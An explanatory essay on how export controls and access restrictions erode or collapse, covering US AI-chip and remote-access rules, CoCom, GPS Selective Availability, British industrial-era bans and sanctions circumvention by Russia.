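# How export controls and access restrictions fail: gradual erosion and abrupt collapse

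## How export controls and access restrictions work

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending a listed good, software or technology abroad without a licence. Governments have used such rules to keep machine tools, computers and satellites from rival states, and since 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The broader term "access restriction" covers any limit on who may use a technology, whether a state or a supplier sets it, and whether or not anything crosses a border. A company that refuses to serve customers in certain countries restricts access even where no export law applies. The target of either is the state, firm or group it is meant to keep from the technology.

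Export controls and access restrictions both tend to lose effect over time, some gradually and some almost at once. How quickly this happens depends largely on which part of the restriction fails.

### One shipment, from seller to user

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell several hundred servers full of AI chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia at the end of 2026. The relevant rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Part 732*, a guide for exporters, reduces a transaction to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

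The manufacturer first looks up the servers on the control list, the official catalogue of items that may need a licence. It classifies them itself, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. If it makes a mistake, it must still get any licence the servers require. Items that BIS regulates but has not listed fall into a residual class, and need a licence only if the buyer, the use or an embargo makes one necessary.

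Whether a chip is listed depends on a performance threshold, the technical level above which a product needs a licence. The first American threshold for AI chips, in October 2022, combined processing performance with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A year later BIS dropped the second measure and added a limit on performance density, roughly the performance per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that without the density limit, buyers could have matched the restricted chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones. Any threshold has this weakness to some degree, because it limits only one or two measurable quantities and engineers can design products to stay just within those limits.

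For most listed items, the exporter next looks up the destination on a chart of countries. If there is an X under the item's reason for control (national security, say, or missile technology), the sale needs a licence. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), advanced chips previously needed a licence for about 40 countries, and also for any company, wherever located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or certain other restricted countries. An independent Malaysian buyer was in neither group. On 19 November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

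The sale may still be exempt from the licence requirement. A licence exception permits a whole class of transactions without individual approval, and BIS bases eligibility on the item, the country, the end use and the end user. The November rule has a similar carve-out. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), buyers in the five countries who have an American headquarters or parent are exempt in return for monthly reports. The Malaysian company in this example has no American parent, so the manufacturer has to apply for a licence.

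A licence is official permission for a particular transaction, and it can impose conditions on the exporter. Officials can begin reviewing an application with a presumption of approval or denial. Under the 2023 chip rules, they presumed approval for many destinations and denial for China.

Someone must also carry out an end-user check to find out whether the buyer is what it claims to be. National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists the measures that Western governments asked of cooperating countries during the Cold War: import certificates, delivery verification papers, and official checks before licensing and after shipment. For AI chips, the seller now does much of this checking. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the seller to keep records of how the data centre vets its own customers, including whether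 there are Chinese owners behind them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, Katten warns, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use.

If the Malaysian company sells half of the servers to a firm in another country two years after they arrive, American law still applies. The re-export rule extends the control to later transfers abroad. Such rules cover goods of American origin wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of controlled American parts, and some that contain no American parts but are the direct product of American technology, software or plant. Under this last provision, the direct-product rule, a chip from an Asian factory can need an American licence. Few governments have tried to control goods so far beyond their borders. The National Academies found in 1991 that no other country in the Western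 control system required re-export authorisations of the American type.

The November 2026 rule also covers changes of use. If the Malaysian data centre keeps all its servers but starts selling large amounts of processing capacity to a Chinese company, it needs a new authorisation.

The early steps in this chain depend on facts the seller can establish, such as the speed of a chip or the country on the order, while the later ones depend on what someone the seller doesn't know will do in the future. Officials can visit a site abroad only if the host government lets them. In 2022 BIS announced that it would treat a sustained refusal as grounds for adding firms there to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to extra licence requirements. This penalises firms when officials can't check a site, but the site still goes unchecked.

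### Why most controls need partners

These controls mainly bind one country's sellers and anyone who handles their goods. If a firm elsewhere offers a comparable product, the target can buy it there, which trade lawyers call foreign availability. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, gives two reasons for countries to act jointly. The first is that controls are more effective when partners close off alternative suppliers and stop re-exports through their own territory. The second is that a country acting alone loses sales to its competitors and may lead customers to avoid its products or develop their own.

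Casey points out that a control applied by only one state still reduces the total supply available to the target, and so may raise the price. A state with a near-monopoly can also make a control work alone for a while, as the United States could in some industries just after the Second World War. But keeping a product from the target usually requires a supplier coalition, the group of states that must all apply the control for it to work. Sometimes one state moves first and recruits the rest. The United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and a few months later the press reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar limits.

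From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia controlled trade with the communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, the main supplier coalition of the Cold War. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members, 17 at most, agreed on common lists by consensus and wrote them into their national laws. Any member could veto another's sale of the most sensitive goods. The committee never published its lists, and Casey notes that secrecy made it easier for European governments to take part despite opposition at home.

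CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and is much looser. It names no target countries, and its members include Russia. No member can veto another's exports. A government must consult a fellow member before approving a sale that member has already refused, but may then go ahead. So a firm whose government refuses a sale can lose the order to a competitor in another member country.

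### Goods, the means of making them, and things that are not goods

Controls also differ in whether they withhold products or the knowledge of how to make them. J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, led a Pentagon study of technology exports in 1976. In a passage Casey quotes at length, he insisted that technology is the know-how for designing and manufacturing a product, and that the product is only the result. A country that learns to build a machine, instead of just buying one, can replace it when it wears out, improve it and sell it to others.

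If a control withholds only a good, the target can therefore still try to make it, and has a reason to, because its own manufacturers gain a protected market. Withholding the means of production as well slows this down. The American rules of October 2022 restricted both. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) describes controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, as well as on chip-making items and the software and technology for production.

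A country can own a good without benefiting from it. Merton writes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (June 2025) that Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union. A survey in 1975, years after the sale, found many of them idle, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. The Soviet Union lacked the organisation to use the machines, a problem that export controls did not cause.

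A supplier has to keep providing a service, so it can cut off a customer by stopping. It cannot take back information once the recipient has a copy, and the recipient can easily make more copies. American rules largely reflect this. BIS treats most publicly available software and technology as outside its regulations, with a few exceptions, such as some encryption software.

### What there is to restrict in AI

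AI involves all of these at once. A model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, the model weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights little by little to improve the model's output. Running the model means applying the finished weights to a new question or task. Training and running both consist of simple arithmetic on a vast scale, and AI chips, many of them descended from graphics processors (GPUs), do many of these calculations at the same time. Compute is the usual word for this processing capacity. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running a single copy takes far fewer, but a service with millions of users needs many copies.

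Chips and the machines that make them are the easiest parts to restrict in the traditional way, because they are physical objects that somebody must ship. Training is an activity inside a building, so a foreign government can restrict it only by restricting what it needs, chiefly chips or access to them.

A model's weights are information that can be copied, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without the developer. Developers impose most restrictions on weights themselves. They keep the file on guarded servers, let customers send in questions over the internet, and can refuse or cut off any customer. A developer that releases an open-weight model, by publishing the file for anyone to download, gives up that power. States have barely begun to regulate weights. In January 2025 BIS created a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning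 those whose developers had not published the weights. The government never enforced the requirement, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records its formal removal in November 2026.

The owner of a data centre can rent out time on its chips as a service, with customers sending programs and data and receiving results over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that for years BIS advised that this was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, several of them in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop such arrangements from defeating the controls on shipments.

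This rule also uses a performance threshold. It applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that combines the speed of the chips with the size of the numbers they handle. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A customer below the threshold can keep renting without triggering this control.

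### What controls are for

The most ambitious aim is denial, where the target never gets the technology. Delay is a more modest aim, and Cold War policy accepted it openly. According to the National Academies, the American controls were meant to "prevent or delay" improvements in the forces of the Warsaw Pact and China. NATO had decided to rely on better weapons rather than match the Pact soldier for soldier, so a delay was enough as long as Western technology kept advancing. The length of the delay is a separate choice. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, argued that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough in fields such as advanced chips, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

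A government may also impose a control only to force the target to pay middlemen or settle for worse equipment. Or it may use the control as a bargaining chip, since it can offer to restore the supply. Casey adds two purposes for which the target's loss hardly matters. Governments sometimes want to signal disapproval, and sometimes they want to keep their own firms out of a trade they consider wrong, such as selling voice-print analysers to states that jail dissidents. A control with that last purpose can succeed even if the target buys the same device elsewhere the next day.

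In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard definition of controls meant to weaken a rival. As Merton quotes him, the object is to reduce another country's military strength "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes the measures. Schelling counted lost military strength among those costs. A control can therefore hurt the target and still be a mistake. It can also meet this standard when new and fail it later, well before its effect reaches zero, because the exporters' losses need not shrink, and may well grow, as the target finds other sources.

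The costs and benefits of export controls are both hard to measure. Merton blames the 1999 US satellite controls for strengthening European competitors, and reports that the US share of the commercial market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. But that period begins four years before the controls, and Casey notes that analysts dispute how much harm the controls caused. A 2000 survey of earlier studies found estimates of the direct cost of export controls ranging from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of US output. The benefits are even harder to measure. In 1986 the CIA judged the Soviet semiconductor industry to be eight or nine years behind the American one. It called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the gap, and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management.

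## What counts as failure, erosion and collapse

A control has failed when it no longer achieves enough of the stated aim of the government or firm that imposed it. The definition has to include the aim because the same flow of goods can mean failure under one aim and success under another. Suppose a government bans exports of a machine tool, and the target still obtains a third of the machines it wanted, two years late and at double the price. The ban has failed if the aim was to deny the target the machines, but it has gained two years if the aim was delay. If the government only wanted to keep its own firms out of the trade, the ban has worked as long as those firms supplied none of the machines.

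Governments often state several aims at once, or change them. A government whose ban has leaked can claim that it only ever wanted delay. The fairest test is to judge a control against the aim stated when it began, and to note any later change separately. Governments can also adopt more ambitious aims, as the United States did for advanced chips in 2022, and a control can then become inadequate even if it leaks no more than before.

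### Leakage, delay and price

The leakage rate is the amount the target obtains despite the control, divided by the amount it would have obtained without it. If a country would have bought 100,000 chips in a year but gets 30,000, the leakage rate is 30 percent. The count should include comparable products from other suppliers. Otherwise the rate would be zero for a control that only made the target switch to a foreign competitor.

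Delay is how much later the target reaches a capability because of the control, and it can be long or short at the same leakage rate. Suppose the chips arrive steadily through the year and the target needs 25,000 for a project. If it gets them in ten months instead of the three it would have taken without the control, the delay is seven months. At the same rates, a project that needs 90,000 chips is delayed by just over two years. But a target that can copy a device from one sample needs only one to get past the control.

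The price is what the target pays beyond the normal cost, including middlemen's margins and the cost of engineers' time spent working around worse equipment. If a target pays triple and gets everything on schedule, the leakage rate is 100 percent and there is no delay, but a government that only wanted to raise the target's costs could still be satisfied. A falling price is harder to interpret, because smuggling may have become easier or the target may have stopped wanting the product.

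All three measures compare what happened with what would have happened without the control. A gap between two countries can have other causes, as the Soviet lag in semiconductors did, so it doesn't measure the delay a control produced. Quantities are also hard to observe. Customs seizures count only the goods that were stopped, and they can rise because of more smuggling or better policing.

### Failure in effect and failure in law

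A control can lose its effect while the rule stays in force. The political scientist Paul Pierson wrote of "gaps" between an institution's design and what it does in practice, and Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, traces them to several sources. Export controls have examples of each. Designers can't foresee every use of what they create, as with a chip threshold that limits only one or two quantities. Many rules are compromises, such as a list that many governments had to agree on, and so are ambiguous from the start. People who lost the original argument, such as exporters who want their customers back, stay around and bend the rules to suit themselves. Circumstances also change after the designers have gone, as when computers keep getting faster.

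Thelen calls one common result drift. In Germany, unions and large manufacturers left the formal system of collective wage bargaining in place, but its agreements came to cover a shrinking group of workers. The American rules on chip shipments drifted similarly as Chinese companies apparently turned to renting chips abroad.

Since law and effect can each go slowly or suddenly, there are four combinations.

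| | Effect goes slowly | Effect goes suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Law changes slowly, or not at all** | Officials relax a rule in steps as the product spreads, as the United States did with its thresholds for computers | Someone copies a secret design, and the rule against exporting it stays in force |
| **Law ends suddenly** | A government repeals a rule that buyers have been getting round for years | A major supplier abandons a control that was still working |

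The table leaves out the reason for the change. A government may retire a control because it no longer wants what the control provides, as when it lifts a wartime embargo after peace comes. Telling retirement from failure requires knowing whether the control still had an effect shortly before it ended, and whether the governments behind it still wanted that effect. CoCom's members ended it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, which looks mostly like retirement, however much had leaked in earlier decades. A government that trades away a working control for a concession may have intended to do so all along. The American licence requirement for model weights is an odder case, because the government never enforced it and its repeal therefore changed little.

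### Speed compared with the time to adjust

Erosion is a loss of effect slow enough for those who rely on the control to adjust. Collapse is the loss of most of the remaining effect too quickly for them to adjust. Neither is defined by a fixed number of months, because people who rely on a control need different amounts of time. Calling a loss erosion or collapse therefore means little without saying who relied on the control. If a control loses most of its effect over 18 months, that is erosion for a ministry that can rewrite its plans in six months, but collapse for an air force that needs five years to field a new radar.

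"Most" here means more than half of the effect the control had just before the loss. By this definition, a control that has already lost nine-tenths of its effect can still collapse by losing the last tenth in a week, though hardly anyone would need to react. So it helps to give, along with the label, how much effect remained before the collapse. A sudden loss of a third of the effect is a setback, not erosion or collapse, and the control may later recover or lose the rest.

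A decline over five years is still erosion, but people don't start adjusting until they notice the loss. If they notice it in the fifth year, they have no more time to adjust than they would after a collapse.

Consider two controls, A and B, on the same product. Without a control, the target would buy 100 units a year.

| Year | A: leakage rate | A: total units obtained | B: leakage rate | B: total units obtained |
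|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 35 | 10% | 20 |
| 3 | 40% | 75 | 10% | 30 |
| 4 | 55% | 130 | 10% | 40 |
| 5 | 70% | 200 | 90% | 130 |

Over the five years, B is the better control. Under B, the target obtains 26 percent of what it would have bought without controls, compared with 40 percent under A. B also causes a longer delay. If deliveries are steady within each year, a project that needs 100 units would take one year without controls, about three years and five months under A, and about four years and eight months under B.

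B is much worse for planning. At the end of year four, an analyst who extends A's trend of 15 points a year will correctly forecast 70 percent for year five. The same method gives 10 percent for B, which is wrong by 80 points. B's record up to then is also the kind that leads people to put off their own preparations.

If a control's effect is 100 percent minus its leakage rate, A never loses more than a third of its remaining effect from one year to the next, while B loses almost nine-tenths in the last step, 80 of its remaining 90 points. For anyone who needs a little over a year to adjust, A erodes and B collapses. But A's effect falls by 60 percent between years two and five, from 75 to 30, and anyone who needs four years to adjust would have to call that a collapse too.

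### Institutions and norms

Political scientists have drawn similar distinctions for other kinds of rules. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that researchers tended to understate how much the economic institutions of rich democracies were changing, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment. They separated the process of change, which can be incremental or abrupt, from its result, which can be continuity or discontinuity. Incremental change may keep an institution going ("reproduction by adaptation") or turn it into something else ("gradual transformation"). Abrupt change may destroy it ("breakdown and replacement") or leave it much as it was ("survival and return").

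Thelen argues that theories of change had concentrated on breakdown, usually after a shock such as defeat in war. Her main counterexample is German vocational training. An authoritarian government set up the system in 1897 to strengthen independent craftsmen against the workers' movement, and by the late twentieth century it had become a foundation of union strength. Its most important revisions happened at times other than the wars and regime changes of that period.

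Separating process from result also works well for controls, because a control can survive a sudden shock or end through a series of small exceptions. *The Survival and Return of Institutions* (Guardiancich, 2011) uses pension reforms in Croatia, Hungary and Poland to develop the least studied of the four combinations of process and result. In one variant, an abrupt reform creates demand for the old incentives, and governments eventually bring them back. A control that a government suspends and later reimposes would fit this pattern.

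Thelen also reports that she and James Mahoney predicted drift would be most likely where defenders of a rule can block formal change and those who apply the rule have wide discretion. CoCom roughly met both conditions, since its common list needed consensus and each member handled its own enforcement. If the prediction holds for export controls, such a regime should lose effect faster than its list shrinks. Thelen's scheme sets no timescale for "abrupt", which describes the change itself, regardless of who is affected or how long they need to prepare.

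International norms are shared standards of proper behaviour among states, such as the ban on torture. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, asked why some norms vanish quickly and others slowly. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, report that Panke and Petersohn identified the trigger as active violation that nobody punishes. The norm is gone when states no longer regard the new practice as a violation. Political Violence at Glance's *How Norms Die* attributes some quick endings to powerful states changing their minds, citing Britain's campaign against the slave trade.

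This applies best to relations within a supplier coalition. If one member sells to the target without consequence, the others are losing orders for a policy that no longer works, so they have a reason to sell too. This can happen quickly when members watch what the others do. It applies less well to smuggling, because a smuggler needs a buyer and a route, and can do business while every government in the coalition still believes in the rule.

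Not everyone accepts that norms die in this way. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. They concluded that the norms had instead become obsolete, changed, or been replaced by others. They also rejected compliance as the main measure of a norm's strength, because a norm can survive many violations. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann take a middle position, considering a norm stable while states still describe breaches as violations and compliance remains fairly high.

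This argument is a weak defence of controls. The success of a control meant to weaken a rival depends on what gets through, and a smuggled chip runs just as fast when other governments condemn the smuggler. The argument is stronger for controls with a moral purpose, which are partly meant to maintain a standard. Percy and Sandholtz's categories are also useful for any control that a government retires or replaces.

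### The degraded GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite network for navigation, is a good test of these definitions because its accuracy is easy to measure. The satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for the military and a coarser one for everyone else. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers expected accuracy of 10 metres from the military code and 100 metres from the civilian one. The civilian signal proved much more accurate than expected, so the government deliberately added errors to it. This feature, Selective Availability, was an access restriction that involved no export. Anyone on earth could receive the signal free, but only authorised users could remove the errors directly.

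Civilians found another way to remove the errors. In differential GPS, a ground station calculates its position from the satellites and compares the result with its precisely known location. The difference is the current error, which the station broadcasts. Nearby receivers have almost the same error, so they subtract the broadcast value from their own readings. This cancels the deliberate error along with much of the natural one. The US Coast Guard ran such stations near major harbours and waterways, removing errors that another part of the government had added. The farm machinery maker John Deere built its own correction service, which grew out of a 1994 meeting of its engineers.

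The United States switched off the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000, on all the satellites at once. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* officially predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives a horizontal error of 2.8 metres for the first few hours. That figure comes from one receiver, while the prediction was for civilian users in general, so the true improvement was probably smaller than a drop from 100 metres to 2.8.

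The restriction failed more suddenly for some users than for others. For a ship's pilot with a correction receiver, it had lost most of its effect years before, so little changed that night. A hiker with a simple handheld set felt its full effect until midnight and none of it minutes later. A hostile military force, the control's intended target, was probably somewhere between the two. It could use corrections near a station or set up its own stations, but a weapon far from any station would have had more trouble. The public accuracy figures describe civilian receivers, so they are of little use for judging how well the control worked against its target.

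The end of Selective Availability was not a collapse under the working definition, at least for the American military, which relied on the restriction. The US government chose the date and had a substitute in mind. According to its page on *Selective Availability*, the military was working on ways to deny GPS in a particular region instead of degrading it worldwide. The restriction's purpose also remained, since the United States still wanted to keep adversaries from using the system. The case is closest to what Percy and Sandholtz call replacement. It also fits Schelling's test of whether a control's benefits justify its drawbacks, because the degradation inconvenienced civilian users everywhere and achieved less as corrections spread.

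The legal side took longer to settle than the switch-off itself. The satellites could still add the errors after May 2000, which worried civilian users even though the government said it would never do so. In September 2007, the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its archived page on *Selective Availability*. The Coast Guard kept its correction service running until 2022 because the service also corrected natural errors.

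### Why the law shows more collapses

American policy ended the restriction on GPS accuracy in a single minute, but the restriction's effect on ships in harbour had faded through the 1990s as more accurate positioning became available to them. Many controls follow the same pattern, because laws change on particular days while their effect changes through thousands of separate transactions that nobody publishes.

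Suppose the government repeals control A at the end of year five, when it has already lost 70 percent of its effect. The repeal removes only the last 30 percent, but someone who has watched only the law sees a sudden loss of the whole control. An increase in a performance threshold can likewise look like a sudden concession, even if buyers could already get computers at the old limit elsewhere.

An observer who watches only the law will miss any collapse that leaves the law in place. That observer will overcount collapses overall only if these missed cases are rarer than late repeals, which look like collapses but come after a restriction has already eroded. For physical goods, late repeals probably are more common, since a target needs a steady supply and one lost shipment seldom gives it everything. But a single copied file of model weights could end most of a restriction's effect in an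 afternoon, and the rule against exporting it might stay in force for years.

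## Circumvention by smuggling, transshipment and the movement of people

Circumvention means obtaining a restricted thing, or the use of it, despite the rule, whether by illegal diversion or through a legal gap. Physical goods usually get past controls in many small shipments. Traders commonly use transshipment, routing goods through a third country to hide the real destination or to make a sale that the rule doesn't cover. Workers who emigrate can also take knowledge with them.

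When a control begins, buyers lose their usual suppliers and don't yet know who will replace them. The first intermediaries find a shipper and a bank willing to handle the trade, repeat the sale, and attract imitators. Officials often learn of a route only after controlled goods turn up or trade statistics jump. They then need time to gather evidence, blacklist a firm or persuade a foreign government to act, and traders may open other routes while they do. The leakage rate therefore tends to rise in steps, with occasional drops when officials close a route. The rise isn't inevitable, because enforcement agencies also learn.

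### What a smuggler has to charge

Suppose a smuggler buys goods for C and sells them for P if they arrive. Officials intercept a shipment with probability q, and the smuggler then loses the goods and pays a further penalty F. On average, a shipment brings in (1 − q)P and costs C + qF. To break even, the smuggler needs a price of at least

(C + qF) / (1 − q)

In the table, the goods cost 100 and the penalty is 50. The last column gives the quantity a buyer with a fixed budget could afford, relative to the quantity they could afford at a price of 100.

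| Chance of interception | Break-even price | Quantity on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 137.5 | 73% |
| 50% | 250 | 40% |
| 80% | 700 | 14% |

The price climbs faster as the chance of interception rises, because the smuggler has to recover the cost of lost shipments from the shrinking number that arrive. Heavier penalties raise the price less in this example. At a 20 percent chance of interception, doubling the penalty raises the price from 137.5 to 150, while doubling the chance of interception raises it to 200.

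Trade stops when the price exceeds what the goods are worth to the buyer. A buyer willing to pay 250 drops out once officials intercept more than half of the shipments, but one willing to pay 1,000 stays until they intercept about 86 percent. Customs officers would struggle to reach that rate when looking for small parts. The same condition applied to the middlemen who diverted Western computers to the Soviet bloc under CoCom and applies to AI chip smugglers today.

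The formula gives only a minimum. A smuggler who fears prison will want more than enough to cover the average loss, and one with no competitors can charge as much as the buyer is willing to pay.

Partial enforcement acts as a tax on the target, except that middlemen collect the money instead of a treasury. This is enough if the government imposing the controls only wanted to raise the target's costs. It can also be enough if the target needs large quantities and has a limited budget, since a price increase from 100 to 250 then cuts its purchases by 60 percent. It achieves little if the target needs only a small quantity. If a missile costs $1 million to build and contains $10,000 worth of foreign chips, quadrupling the price of the chips raises the cost of the missile by 3 percent.

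### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills at home. A law of 1719 forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and punished anyone who enticed them. The main worry then was the loss of iron founders and watchmakers, but after 1750 foreign agents turned to the new textile industry. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes one of them, John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester who worked for the French government for decades. He collected details of English processes, obtained samples and tools, and persuaded experienced workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with further Acts that banned the export of essential tools and machines and restricted travel by skilled workers. The bans later covered drawings and models too.

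Technology was hardest to contain when it left with emigrants. A customs officer could open a crate, but couldn't tell by looking whether a passenger who called himself a farm labourer knew how to build a spinning machine. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 having memorised the designs, and by the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. American manufacturing societies had encouraged skilled workers to come since the 1780s. According to the book *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, France also kept bringing in key British workers despite the Act of 1719.

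Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* explains that buying a machine or learning its design was often not enough for foreign manufacturers to make progress, and that they needed experienced engineers and workers on site. Emigrants who knew a machine could also assemble it abroad from smuggled parts.

The historian David Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, the government body that coordinated much of the enforcement. His article *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes that between 1780 and 1843 the policy became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement", despite the officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a set of online notes on the article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it. An insurer who covers smuggled cargo has to estimate the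 chance of interception, so a market in such insurance suggests that the risk was familiar and tolerable.

Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines, though from 1825 the government could license exceptions. A machine-builder could now lawfully move to France and build machines that his former employer in Manchester might be refused a licence to export. According to Grace's Guide, many British industrialists had opposed the policy, partly because it shrank their market and partly because it encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery. Parliament ended the remaining machinery controls in 1843.

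In Jeremy's account, the bans eroded gradually, and the two repeals came late in that process. The delay the bans caused is much harder to estimate. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region from 1770 to 1820, found that local entrepreneurs acquired only parts of the new textile technology. Market forces, technical constraints and people trying to help or hinder the transfer all shaped what they acquired and when, so some of the delay would have occurred without any ban.

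### Battlefield electronics for Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition including the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan restricted exports of goods that Russia needs to make weapons. The coalition's common high-priority list now has 50 product types, from integrated circuits to machine tools. Russia has stopped publishing detailed trade statistics, so researchers rely either on Russian customs records obtained through unofficial channels or on the sales that other countries report. Estimates based on the two sources are rather different.

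Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used records of individual Russian imports, covering the 45 product types then on the list. They compared monthly averages before and after the controls:

| Period | Average monthly imports | Change from before the controls |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion | |
| March to July 2022 | $565 million | −45.5% |
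| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | about 0% |
| January to October 2023 | $932 million | −10.0% |

The starting average includes a burst of buying in the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was preparing for war. Without that quarter, the average would be roughly $890 million, slightly below imports in 2023. Imports under a wider set of 485 product codes, which the researchers chose themselves, recovered less and were still down 28.8 percent in 2023.

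The same records show how far third-country sellers had rerouted the trade. Goods from companies headquartered in the coalition made up at least 43.9 percent of the battlefield goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, but only 4.8 percent of the goods were shipped from coalition territory. China shipped 53.2 percent and Hong Kong 22.7 percent.

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compares Russia's sanctioned imports with similar unsanctioned ones to separate the effect of the controls from everything else the war changed. It uses Russian customs data up to December 2023 and covers a much broader range of products than weapons electronics. Imports of sanctioned products from countries that had banned their export fell by 55 percent relative to the comparison group, while imports of sanctioned products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey,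 rose by nearly 150 percent. Because the records list both the country of origin and the country of shipment, the researchers could tell that almost all of this increase was rerouting. About two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Imports of sanctioned products from all countries combined fell by 27 percent, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss. Russian firms that had depended on these imports lost 14 percent of their revenue compared with other firms.

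The newest estimates, from the Kyiv School of Economics, use sales to Russia reported by its trading partners. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their earlier level in 2022 and then partly recovered through China. The July edition (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) put China's share at about 75 percent and reported that the value of total imports had stayed down by more than half for an extended period.

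That is a much bigger fall than the 10 percent shown in the customs records for 2023. Partner reports miss some trade, since the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures and other governments have reasons to hide sales. Risinger and colleagues say that their method undercounts circumvention. The Russian records also have gaps, especially for trade with neighbouring members of Russia's customs union. The true fall probably lies between the two estimates, and the controls clearly reduced supply for a while.

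The April edition also gives two examples of supply routes to Russia that grew sharply and then shrank. In 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of electronic components and related equipment from India. Purchases reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they could face penalties for handling such trade, and by September purchases had fallen to $7 million. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025.

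### The price Russia pays

In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared Russia's import volumes in 2021 and 2023 and found that suppliers in non-sanctioning countries had fully replaced lost imports for 73 percent of products on the high-priority list. They also compared the prices of the same product from the same country across different destinations, before and after the invasion, up to June 2024. They found that Russian buyers were paying 122 percent more for high-priority goods from non-sanctioning countries.

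Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that sellers' prices rose by about 45 percent and the ratio of the delivered price to the seller's price by about 53 percent. Together, these compound to a rise of 122 percent. The ratio is meant to capture freight and insurance, though it may also include undeclared margins. They found no clear evidence that the re-export of Western goods had pushed up sellers' prices. They think these prices rose mainly because suppliers had fewer competitors and widened their margins. If so, prices were well above the smuggler's break-even price, and the premium would shrink if more sellers entered the market, even with enforcement unchanged.

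Risinger and Hilgenstock measured the premium differently, by calculating an average price per item each month, capping extreme values and weighting the results by quantity. By 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300 percent, or four times what China's other customers paid. Machine tools carried a similar premium and were the only group on the list whose imports had grown. But across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war, because non-Chinese suppliers in the two largest product groups charged little more than the world price, or less. Russia also paid China a premium before the invasion, possibly because it was buying better versions of the same products, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

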